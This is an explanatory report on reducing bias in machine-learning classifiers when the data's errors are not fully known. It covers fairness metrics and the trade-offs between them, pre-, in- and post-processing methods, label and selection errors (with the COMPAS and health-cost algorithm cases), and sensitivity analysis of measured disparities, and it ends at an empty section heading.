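# Reducing bias in machine learning when the biases in the data are not fully known

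## What bias mitigation does and what it needs to know

Bias mitigation is any change to a machine-learning model's data, training or outputs meant to reduce unfair differences between groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use these models to help decide whom to lend to, interview, treat or detain, and the law in many countries forbids them to discriminate on protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity. The research is fairly young. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on methods for tabular data, with fewer than ten a year up to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Most of these methods compare a model with data and adjust something until the groups look more alike. If the data contain errors that nobody has fully identified, those errors affect the comparison too.

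### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person, called features, and returns a yes or a no. A learning algorithm builds the rule from past records, each pairing a person's features with a label, the recorded outcome. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes the usual two steps. The algorithm first fits a score $r(x)$ that comes as close as possible to the labels. In the ideal case $r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, the share of people with features $x$ whose label $Y$ is positive. The classifier then returns a yes if the score is above a threshold. The best threshold is one half if wrongly selecting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, and higher if wrongly selecting someone is worse.

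A good score means agreement with the labels, which may not match the outcome that matters. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the example of data on criminal defendants. The data record whether the police caught a defendant reoffending, but a court wants to know whether the defendant reoffended at all. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no recorded reoffence did reoffend. If the police catch members of one group more often than another, a fairness test on these records can mislead.

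The target population, the people the model will be used on, may also differ from the people in the records. A bank may train a model on last decade's borrowers and use it to lend to this year's, or train it in one region and lend in another. The learning algorithm receives only features and labels, so it has no information about these differences.

### Four ways to compare two groups

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A model selects or rejects applicants from two groups of 1,000, and the records show whether each applicant, including those rejected, was qualified. Real records often lack outcomes for rejected people. The arithmetic is the same whether the applicants want a job, a loan or a university place.

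| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 320 |
| Recorded as unqualified | 500 | 600 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 44% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 80% | 73% |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, which is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 320 of 400 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. A model satisfies equal opportunity if its true positive rates match across groups, and equalized odds if its false positive rates match as well. The model in the example satisfies both criteria exactly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

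The example fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, by six percentage points. It would still pass the "four-fifths rule" of US employment guidelines, under which the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, since 44 divided by 50 is 88%. Hardt and colleagues objected that a firm can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They also objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. Predictive parity requires that the same share of those selected be qualified in each group. The example fails this too, since 400 of the 500 people selected from one group are qualified (80%), compared with 320 of the 440 selected from the other (73%).

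Figures like these carry sampling error. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the habit of comparing one number with a fixed threshold, which produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. With 1,000 people per group, the six-point gap in selection rates has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. With 100 per group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −8 to 20 points, so the data could not rule out a gap of zero.

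### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

The obstacle to tuning the model until all four rows match is that the two groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of each group recorded as qualified, which is 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are qualified (its base rate) times the true positive rate, plus the share who are unqualified times the false positive rate. If two groups have base rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ but the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, their selection rates differ by $(p_A - p_B)(t - f)$, which here is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or $t = f$. A model with $t = f$ is useless because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

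For predictive parity, Chouldechova derived an identity that holds within any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of the selected who are qualified, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. For group B, the equation gives the correct FPR of $(0.4/0.6) \times (120/320) \times 0.8 = 0.2$. If $p$ differs between two groups and PPV does not, FPR and TPR cannot both match unless the model selects no unqualified people. If the developer requires 80% of those selected in group B to be qualified, as in group A, and keeps the 320 qualified selections, the model can select only 80 unqualified people. Group B's false positive rate then drops to 13%, compared with 20% in group A. Keeping it at 20% while meeting the 80% requirement would mean selecting 480 qualified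 people, but only 400 people in group B are recorded as qualified.

This explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the records. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence, and with that difference a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. She thinks it may be better in some cases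 to give up predictive parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The first is calibration within groups, which means that of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% are in fact positive. The second is balance for the positive class, which means that positive people have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, is the same condition for negative people.

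The running example shows why. Let $y$ be the average score of qualified people and $x$ that of unqualified people. Balance requires $y$ to be the same in A and B, and likewise $x$. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so $0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5$ and $0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4$. Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by 0.1 gives $y - x = 1$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0.

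Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximate versions of the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. A developer can still choose how much of one criterion to give up for another. Benger and Ligett studied relaxed versions of sufficiency, which is close to calibration within groups, and separation, which is equalized odds extended to scores. They showed that the two trade off along a convex frontier when the features reveal group membership. When the features reveal it only in part, full sufficiency may be impossible to achieve.

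All of this is calculated from the recorded labels. Wrong labels don't invalidate the theorems, but they do change the base rates that go into them.

### Three places to intervene

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does little to reduce bias. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with sex or ethnicity, and a model with enough of them can reconstruct the attribute. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, where each site visited is weak evidence of gender but the whole history is strong evidence. Developers therefore adjust the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). Hort and colleagues counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, some of them under more than one heading. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning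 Software* (2025) found the same order in projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use fairness toolkits, with in-processing in 44.8% of them, pre-processing in 37.9% and post-processing in 17.2%.

**Reweighing the data.** Reweighing gives each record a weight based on its group and label, so that the two are unrelated in the weighted data. The weight is the number of records with that group and label that would be expected if the two were independent, divided by the actual number. If the 2,000 example records are the training data, 900 people are qualified overall, so the expected number is 450 in each group. Qualified people therefore get a weight of 450/500 = 0.9 in A and 450/400 = 1.125 in B, while unqualified people get 1.1 in A and about 0.92 in B. Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 45%, and training proceeds as usual. An older, related method called "massaging" reaches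 the same 45% by relabeling 50 borderline people in A as unqualified and 50 in B as qualified.

Evidence is mixed on how well pre-processing, which changes the training data, reduces bias in the trained model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that classifiers trained on pre-processed data could remain substantially unfair. By contrast, in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data generated with privacy protection, pre-processing removed the original model's bias and much of what the synthetic data had added. Reweighing reduced accuracy somewhat, though less than the other pre-processing methods did.

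**Constraining the training.** Agarwal and colleagues put the fairness metric into the training problem itself. For demographic parity, the task is to find the classifier with the fewest errors such that each group's selection rate lies within a margin $c$ of the overall rate:

$$\min_h P(h(X) \neq Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) - P(h(X)=1)| \le c \ \text{ for every group } a$$

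Here $h$ is the classifier and $A$ the protected attribute. The algorithm alternates between raising a penalty on whichever constraint the current classifiers violate most and training an ordinary classifier after converting the penalties into losses for individual records. In the running example the overall selection rate is 47%, so group B's rate is three percentage points too low. The penalty lowers the loss for selecting someone from B and raises it for selecting someone from A, which pushes the next classifier to select more people from B and fewer from A. The process stops when neither step can improve much on the average so far, and the final model picks at random among the classifiers trained along the way.

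The user sets the margin. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard descriptions of mitigation methods, points out that two groups can still differ by twice that amount, because one may be above the average and the other below it. The method handles equalized odds in the same way, but makes the comparison separately for people with positive labels and people with negative labels. It needs the protected attribute for training but not for later decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to outcomes with more than two classes. The arithmetic above applies to any extension, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their guarantees become vacuous if the user demands contradictory metrics.

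Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's outputs by choosing separate thresholds for each group, without changing the model. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group, chosen so that the true positive rates match. A single threshold per group rarely matches both error rates, so equalized odds usually also requires some randomness, with people who score between two thresholds selected by a weighted coin toss. The method needs the joint distribution of score, group and outcome to choose the thresholds, and each applicant's group to apply them.

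"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested these criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and repayment as the positive outcome. It assumed that a lender profits when at least 82% of borrowers do not default. Using one threshold for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would have repaid, Black people were much less likely than white people to qualify. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds earned less than equal opportunity because it prevents the lender from being more accurate for any group than for the group that the score predicts worst.

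### What the methods take as correct

The three methods would treat the running example differently. Reweighing treats the gap between base rates of 50% and 40% as a defect in the data and removes it. The threshold method, set to equalized odds, changes nothing because the error rates already match, so it in effect accepts the gap as a fact about the applicants. We cannot tell from the records which treatment of the gap is right.

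Each method also relies on the labels of individual people. Reweighing changes how much a record counts but not its label, so someone in group B wrongly recorded as unqualified remains an example of an unqualified person, with a weight of 0.92. The constrained method counts errors against the recorded label even when its fairness constraint doesn't use that label. The thresholds come directly from recorded outcomes. In all three methods, the developer assumes that the recorded group memberships are correct and that the people in the data resemble the target population.

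Hardt and colleagues advised users to "choose reliable target variables", warned that the measurement of the target might be biased, and did not regard passing their test as proof of fairness. They also showed that perfect labels would not be enough. They constructed two situations. In one, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses only income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no metric computed from those three can distinguish them. *Classification* argues that equalising error rates against an inadequate target "does no good", and that where people cannot agree on an adequate one, the right course may be to stop using supervised learning for the task.

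Suppose some of the 600 people in group B recorded as unqualified were actually qualified, and group A's records are correct. The model's measured true positive rate is still 80% in both groups, and a developer who had chosen equalized odds would leave the model unchanged. No calculation on the 2,000 records alone would reveal the mistake.

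## Listing what could be wrong with the data

A developer will look for an error in the data only after suspecting it, so the work starts with a written list of ways the data may be wrong. Each entry should state how the error would arise and what signs it might leave. The list has to come from people who know how the records were made, such as loan officers, nurses and loan applicants. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends developing predictive algorithms together with the people they are likely to affect, because those people know the history behind the data.

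### Five kinds of error

The label is a good place to start, because it may be a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants good employees and trains a model to predict performance-review scores from CVs. Nobody can observe employee quality directly, but the review scores are already in a database. Social scientists call an unobservable quality like this a construct, and a measurement has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to. One way to check is to compare the measurement with other evidence of the same quality. If two groups of salespeople sell equally well but one gets lower reviews, the reviews probably reflect something besides quality.

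A label may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Fawkes and colleagues note that performance reviews often reflect quality less closely for some groups and are also too low for them on average. The weaker link to quality makes it harder for a model to tell good employees from bad ones in that group, while the low average makes the whole group look worse. Features can have the same problem. Kusner and Loftus point out that a defendant's number of previous offences partly reflects past policing and plea bargaining, so two people who behaved alike may have different records. Error may differ between groups if the gap between them changes with who does the measuring, for example if it shrinks when assessors don't know whom they are assessing.

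Selection can bias the data even if every label is correct. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so it has selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through. If its loan officers used to hold applicants from group B to a higher standard, the group B borrowers in its records are probably more likely to repay than the group B applicants the model will assess. The bank usually still has the application forms of the people it rejected, so it can compare their incomes and debts with those of the borrowers. If either is very different, the repayment records are a poor guide to whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

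Some people are missing from hiring data because they never applied. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that "women candidates know not to apply to", which can look fair when an auditor compares the people it hired with the people who applied. The auditor has to decide whether to compare hires with the firm's own applicants or with everyone who applies for similar jobs, and Fawkes and colleagues think no general rule can settle this. Groups can also be dropped when the data is prepared. Communities and Crime, a dataset that researchers use to predict crime rates, leaves out many Midwestern communities because of a controversy over how rape statistics were reported. A developer can find gaps like these by comparing each group's share of the data with an outside count such as a census.

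The last kind of error comes from the organisation's own policies. A lender sets interest rates as well as approving loans, and a higher rate makes default more likely. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group would repay at the standard rate, but the bank charges group B more, and 100 of that group's 500 default as a result. The records show repayment rates of 50% for group A and 40% for group B, the same base rates as in the running example. The defaults are recorded correctly, but the bank's policy caused the whole difference between the groups. Fawkes and colleagues call this extra-classificatory policy bias, because the policy lies outside the classifier. It might show up as a difference in repayment between borrowers who have similar incomes and loans but pay different interest rates.

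### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known proxy label error comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the label was the patient's total medical cost. The algorithm predicted this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as a feature.

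The researchers had both the insurance claims and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

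A check against the recorded label, cost, would have missed all of this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this test the algorithm was well calibrated, and if anything it slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' attitudes. Average costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients cost 12% more than white patients on average, but they had 58% more active chronic conditions.

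The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate the effect on who gets help. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically put forward patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from swapping patients by hand, though people often quote them as the results of a repaired algorithm.

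In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
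| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from health-care cost to number of chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of patients ranked at highest risk. Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so the choice of label had to be based on the programme's purpose, not on accuracy.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label combining health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias when enrolling patients in the hospital's programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions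 within each score band would have raised their share to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most and assumed that these were the sickest. A diagnosis also requires a doctor to see the patient, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94). If doctors missed some of their illnesses as a result, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one.

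### How common these errors are

Fawkes and colleagues looked for three of these errors in the public datasets on which researchers test fairness methods. They excluded datasets with no real decision behind them, which they say left 14. They report that 69% had proxy bias, 85% had selection bias and 85% had bias from the organisation's own policies. All had at least one of the three, and 61% had all three. These figures don't match the appendix, which lists only 12 datasets with a real decision and marks 9 (75%) for proxy bias, 11 (92%) for selection bias and 11 (92%) for policy bias. On either count, few of the datasets are free of selection or policy bias.

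These judgements about how each dataset came about don't measure how large the errors are. The label in a bank marketing dataset is whether a customer signs up, which is exactly what the bank wants to know. The authors found only selection bias there, which arose because the bank reached its customers by phone and some didn't answer. Two credit datasets record default only for existing customers, whose credit limits the lender had set. A diabetes dataset uses readmission to hospital as a proxy for illness, which the authors consider "fairly reasonable".

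Researchers test mitigation methods on these datasets, so a good benchmark result may not hold for the true outcomes.

### From a suspicion to an assumption

A causal diagram makes a suspicion precise by showing each variable as a node and drawing an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. For the health algorithm, arrows run from race to illness and from illness to cost. The suspicion that Black patients get less care than they need adds a third arrow, from race to cost, that bypasses illness. Without this arrow, equally ill patients should cost the same whatever their race. The researchers could test this because they had a separate measure of illness, and they found the difference of $1,801. It fell to $1,144 when they compared patients with the same specific illnesses rather than the same number of illnesses, so the size of the effect depends on how one measures illness.

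Such a test needs information from outside the original records. Kusner and Loftus explain that different diagrams can fit the same data, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. They suggest, for example, showing health professionals two patient profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups. Even this may underestimate discrimination, since ethnicity affects much more than a name.

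The running example shows how much one arrow can matter. Suppose 100 of the 600 people in group B recorded as unqualified were in fact qualified, and there are no other errors. In the first diagram, a person's features have no direct effect on whether the record is wrong, so every qualified person in group B was equally likely to be misrecorded. The 400 people recorded as qualified are then like a random sample of the 500 who were qualified, and the measured true positive rate of 80% applies to all 500. The model therefore selected about 80 of the 100 misrecorded people, and its false positive rate is about 8%, not the measured 20%.

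The recording error could also depend on the features, which would add an arrow from features to the recording error. For example, the assessors may have overlooked 100 qualified people with unusual careers, all of whom the model rejects. The model has then selected only 320 of the 500 qualified people, a true positive rate of 64%. The 2,000 records are the same in both cases.

Fawkes and colleagues proved the general version of the first result. If the only errors are positive people recorded as negative, and features don't directly affect the error, the measured true positive rate of each group is correct however many errors there are. They also warn that such an assumption can give a false sense of security if it is unrealistic. They advise starting the analysis with few assumptions and adding others one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

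Where no evidence is available, the analyst can vary the size of the suspected error and calculate what range of disparities would be possible at each size. Fawkes and colleagues choose one number to vary for each error. A lender's list might look like this:

| Suspicion | Arrow to add | Evidence that would test it | Number to vary without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at some branches wrongly record late payments as defaults | Group → recorded default | A recheck of a sample of accounts | Share of labels that are wrong |
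| Loan officers rejected good borrowers on impressions they never wrote down | Unrecorded impressions → approval | Rejected applicants' repayments to other lenders | Share of the population missing from the data |
| Higher interest rates caused defaults in group B | Interest rate → repayment | Repayment among similar borrowers before and after a rate change | Average effect of the rate on repayment |

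### What documentation and quality scores can show

Good documentation records who collected the data, from whom, how they defined the label and what they removed. These details are often enough to make a reader suspect a bias. Anyone who read that the health algorithm's label was total medical cost could have asked whether equally ill patients incur the same costs. A reader cannot tell from the Communities and Crime table alone why some communities are absent, but a note on how its makers compiled it can give the reason.

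ETSI, a European standards organisation for information technology, defined 18 data quality metrics, with formulas, in *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that the group that developed the metrics also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset. ETSI tried eight of the metrics on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records from which researchers predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The data scored 99.1% for completeness, 100% for coverage and 100% for label quality.

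A dataset can score well on completeness and coverage and still represent people poorly. Completeness is the share of cells that are not empty. The score correctly reflected that about 5.6% of the occupations were missing, but a bank's file of approved borrowers could score 100% despite omitting every rejected applicant, because only empty cells in the file lower the score. Coverage is the share of expected categories that appear in the data. ETSI assumed that the expected categories were the census's five racial groups, so a single person from each would have been enough for full marks.

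Label quality is the share of labels that match a "gold standard" checked by experts. The census data has no such standard, so ETSI confirmed that all 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, less than half a percent of the 32,561 records, had the high-income label. The health algorithm's label would probably score well on this metric too if the gold standard were the hospital's bills.

Two of the metrics deal with bias directly. Measurement bias is the average difference between recorded and true values, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If assessors underrate half of the applicants by ten points and overrate the other half by ten, the average is zero. Calculating it separately for each group would avoid this, but only if someone knows the true values. For representation bias, ETSI divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. In the census data, 10.9% of women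 and 30.6% of men had high incomes, which gives a ratio of 0.36, well below the usual warning level of 0.8. The ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the gap is a real difference in pay or a recording error. Despite its name, the metric also doesn't measure how many people from each group are in the data, so it doesn't reflect the fact that women make up only a third of these records.

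ETSI acknowledges much of this. It concludes that inspecting a dataset is often not enough to measure its quality, and that it is often impossible to calculate the accuracy of demographic data without an outside source such as tax records.

A European standard for the quality of AI datasets, prEN 18284, is being drafted. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence – Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the German standards body's page for the draft, gives September 2024 as the start of the project. The standard is meant to define metrics and methods for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data, while a separate draft, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. A developer must know the target population to assess representativeness, and the true values to assess correctness. Of the four criteria, relevance is the closest to the problem with the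 health algorithm, because cost data can be correct and complete even when cost is the wrong thing to predict.

Sometimes the missing fact exists in another database, as the patients' illnesses did, and the developer can find it by linking the two. In other cases nobody recorded it, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, or what offences someone committed without being caught. A lender can get some of this information in future by lending to a few applicants it would normally reject. For past decisions, it can only try different assumptions about whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

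## Measuring disparity when recorded outcomes are wrong or missing

A fairness metric calculated from faulty records may be wrong, but usually only within limits. An analyst who has some idea how many outcomes are wrong or missing can work out the lowest and highest values the true metric could have. Statisticians call this partial identification. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation, assuming larger and larger errors, to find out how large an error would overturn a conclusion.

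### A range instead of a single figure

In the running example, the measured true positive rate is 80% and the measured false positive rate 20% in both groups. Suppose again that the assessors misrecorded 100 qualified people in group B as unqualified and made no other mistakes. The model selected some number $k$ of these 100 people. Group B then really has 500 qualified people, of whom the model selected $320 + k$, and 500 unqualified people, of whom it selected $120 - k$:

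$$\text{TPR}_B = \frac{320 + k}{500} \qquad \text{FPR}_B = \frac{120 - k}{500}$$

The value of $k$ is unknown and could be any number from 0 to 100. Group B's true positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 84%, and its false positive rate anywhere from 24% down to 4%. The previous section gave two cases from this range. The model selected 80 of the misrecorded people in one and none in the other. Every value of $k$ produces the same 2,000 records, so analyzing them further cannot narrow the range. The selection rates don't depend on the labels, so they stay at 50% and 44%.

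Although this range is wide, it is enough to show that the model cannot satisfy equalized odds if 100 people in group B are misrecorded, even though it does so exactly on the records. Group B's true positive rate matches group A's 80% only if $k$ is 80, and its false positive rate matches group A's 20% only if $k$ is 20. Group B's two rates add up to 88% for any value of $k$, while group A's add up to 100%, so at least one of the rates must differ between the groups by six points or more.

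Sampling error widens the range of 64% to 84% for the true positive rate. With 500 qualified people, each end is uncertain by three or four points, so a cautious analyst would report roughly 60% to 87%. A larger sample with the same share of misrecorded people would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the range of 64% to 84%.

### The general procedure

In the example, a single unknown number, $k$, stood for everything missing from the records. Fawkes and colleagues developed a procedure for more complicated cases. It works for most metrics that are calculated only from each person's group, label and decision.

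1. Draw a causal graph showing how the data differ from what the analyst wants to measure. The features can be left out as long as the graph keeps an unobserved common cause in their place.
2. Choose a number $\delta$ for the size of the error, such as the share of labels that are wrong, and state any other assumptions, such as that all the errors go in one direction.
3. Find the lowest and highest values of the metric among all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and the assumptions. Then repeat this for other values of $\delta$.

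If $\mathcal{M}(\delta)$ is the set of causal models that fit and $Q$ is the metric, the third step solves two optimisation problems:

$$\min_{C \in \mathcal{M}(\delta)} Q(C) \;\le\; Q_{\text{true}} \;\le\; \max_{C \in \mathcal{M}(\delta)} Q(C)$$

A computer can solve these problems because each variable takes only a few values, so there are finitely many types of people. In the running example, a type is a combination of true outcome, recorded label and decision, and the unknowns are how many people there are of each type. The solver repeatedly divides the possibilities into smaller regions and discards regions that cannot contain the lowest or highest value. If it stops early, its limits are still valid but wider than necessary.

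This is the result for group B with different numbers of misrecorded people:

| Qualified people misrecorded | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of the selected who are qualified | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 73% | 44% |
| 20 | 76–81% | 17–21% | 73–77% | 44% |
| 50 | 71–82% | 13–22% | 73–84% | 44% |
| 100 | 64–84% | 4–24% | 73–95% | 44% |

A developer might tolerate a gap of up to five percentage points in true positive rates. If the outcomes of 27 of the 1,000 people in group B are recorded wrongly, the true gap could be larger than that. The developer can then ask the assessors whether 27 mistakes in 1,000 records is plausible, which is much easier to answer than whether the records are biased.

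The procedure depends on the graph being right. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) addresses uncertainty about the graph by using several. Its algorithm finds the graphs that fit the data, drops those that contradict what experts know, and pools the results from the rest into one interval. The paper applies this to questions such as how a defendant's risk score would have changed if the defendant had been of a different race.

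### Uncaught offences and the COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS records show who was rearrested, but some people reoffend without being caught. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how many such people it would take to overturn the published findings about the score. They assumed that everyone rearrested had reoffended and, to keep the algebra short, that the records of Black defendants were correct. Under these assumptions, their error parameter, $\alpha$, is the share of white defendants who reoffended but were not rearrested. It can also represent how much more common this is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

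The available evidence on whether $\alpha$ is above zero differs by type of crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

Fogliato and colleagues derived limits for each error rate. Let $p_{01}$ be the share of white defendants who got a high-risk rating and were not rearrested, and $p_{00}$ the share who got a low-risk rating and were not rearrested. Then:

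$$\frac{p_{01} - \alpha}{p_{00} + p_{01} - \alpha} \;\le\; \text{FPR}_{\text{true}} \;\le\; \frac{p_{01}}{p_{00} + p_{01} - \alpha}$$

Substituting group B's figures from the running example ($p_{01} = 0.12$, $p_{00} = 0.48$ and $\alpha = 0.1$) gives 4% and 24%, as before. They also proved the general version of the conflict between $k = 80$ and $k = 20$. The measured true positive rate is right only if the model selects the hidden positives as often as the recorded positives, but the measured false positive rate is right only if it selects them as often as the recorded negatives, so the two rates can't both be right for any useful model.

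Some people had responded to ProPublica by arguing that COMPAS had unequal error rates only because the groups reoffended at different rates. To test this, Fogliato and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 12%, which raises the white reoffence rate from 39% to 51%, the same as the Black rate. The disparities were larger than the measured ones for most ways of dividing the uncaught reoffenders between high-risk and low-risk ratings. The measured false positive rate for white defendants was 23%, and with $\alpha$ at 12% the formula puts the true rate between about 4% and 29%. The rate for Black defendants was nearly twice 23%, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains however the uncaught reoffenders are divided.

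The evidence in COMPAS's favour is more fragile. Its defenders pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates, and a standard statistical test on the records finds no significant difference ($p = 0.49$). Just 20 uncaught white reoffenders would make the difference significant if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be uncaught, the number needed rises to 30. Passing the test on arrest data is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS is well calibrated for reoffending, although these are worst cases, chosen to push the test past its threshold, and don't show that it is badly calibrated.

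Hidden errors can also make a sound model look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and on those records it overestimated the risk of white offenders. The miscalibration would disappear if 1,001 of the white offenders had reoffended without being caught, which would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders, caught or not. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to correct the miscalibration could therefore add bias, and would widen the gap in outcomes between the groups.

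### Which metrics are most fragile

Fawkes and colleagues tried their procedure on the Adult census dataset, using a model trained to satisfy equalized odds. They allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data. With both errors near these limits, the upper bound on the disparity reached the metric's maximum value.

This is partly because women with high incomes make up only about 3.6% of the records in Adult. If 5% of all labels may be wrong and the errors can fall anywhere, they could change the label of every one of these women, so the group's true positive rate could be almost anything. Assuming that no group has more than its share of the errors would narrow the range a great deal. The 5% figures are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how many of the labels are wrong.

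They then trained 18 classifiers on each of the 14 benchmark datasets, combining three types of model with six fairness metrics, and calculated how large the disparity could be at different sizes of error. On average, demographic parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than parity in either of its two error rates alone, because it measures the larger of the two gaps. The order varied between datasets. On the German credit and law school data, for example, the most fragile metrics were equal false negative rates and negative predictive parity, which requires the same share of rejected people to be unqualified in each group.

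Wrong labels cannot affect a measurement of demographic parity, because the metric doesn't use labels, but people missing from the data can. A developer who cares about missed patients or wrongly detained defendants still needs a metric that uses outcomes, and has to accept a wider range of possible values for the disparity.

The combined effect of several data errors can be hard to predict from their separate effects. In the Adult data, wrong labels and missing people together widened the range for error rates by roughly the sum of their separate effects. For predictive parity, they widened the range by less than the sum.

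### When an added assumption is false

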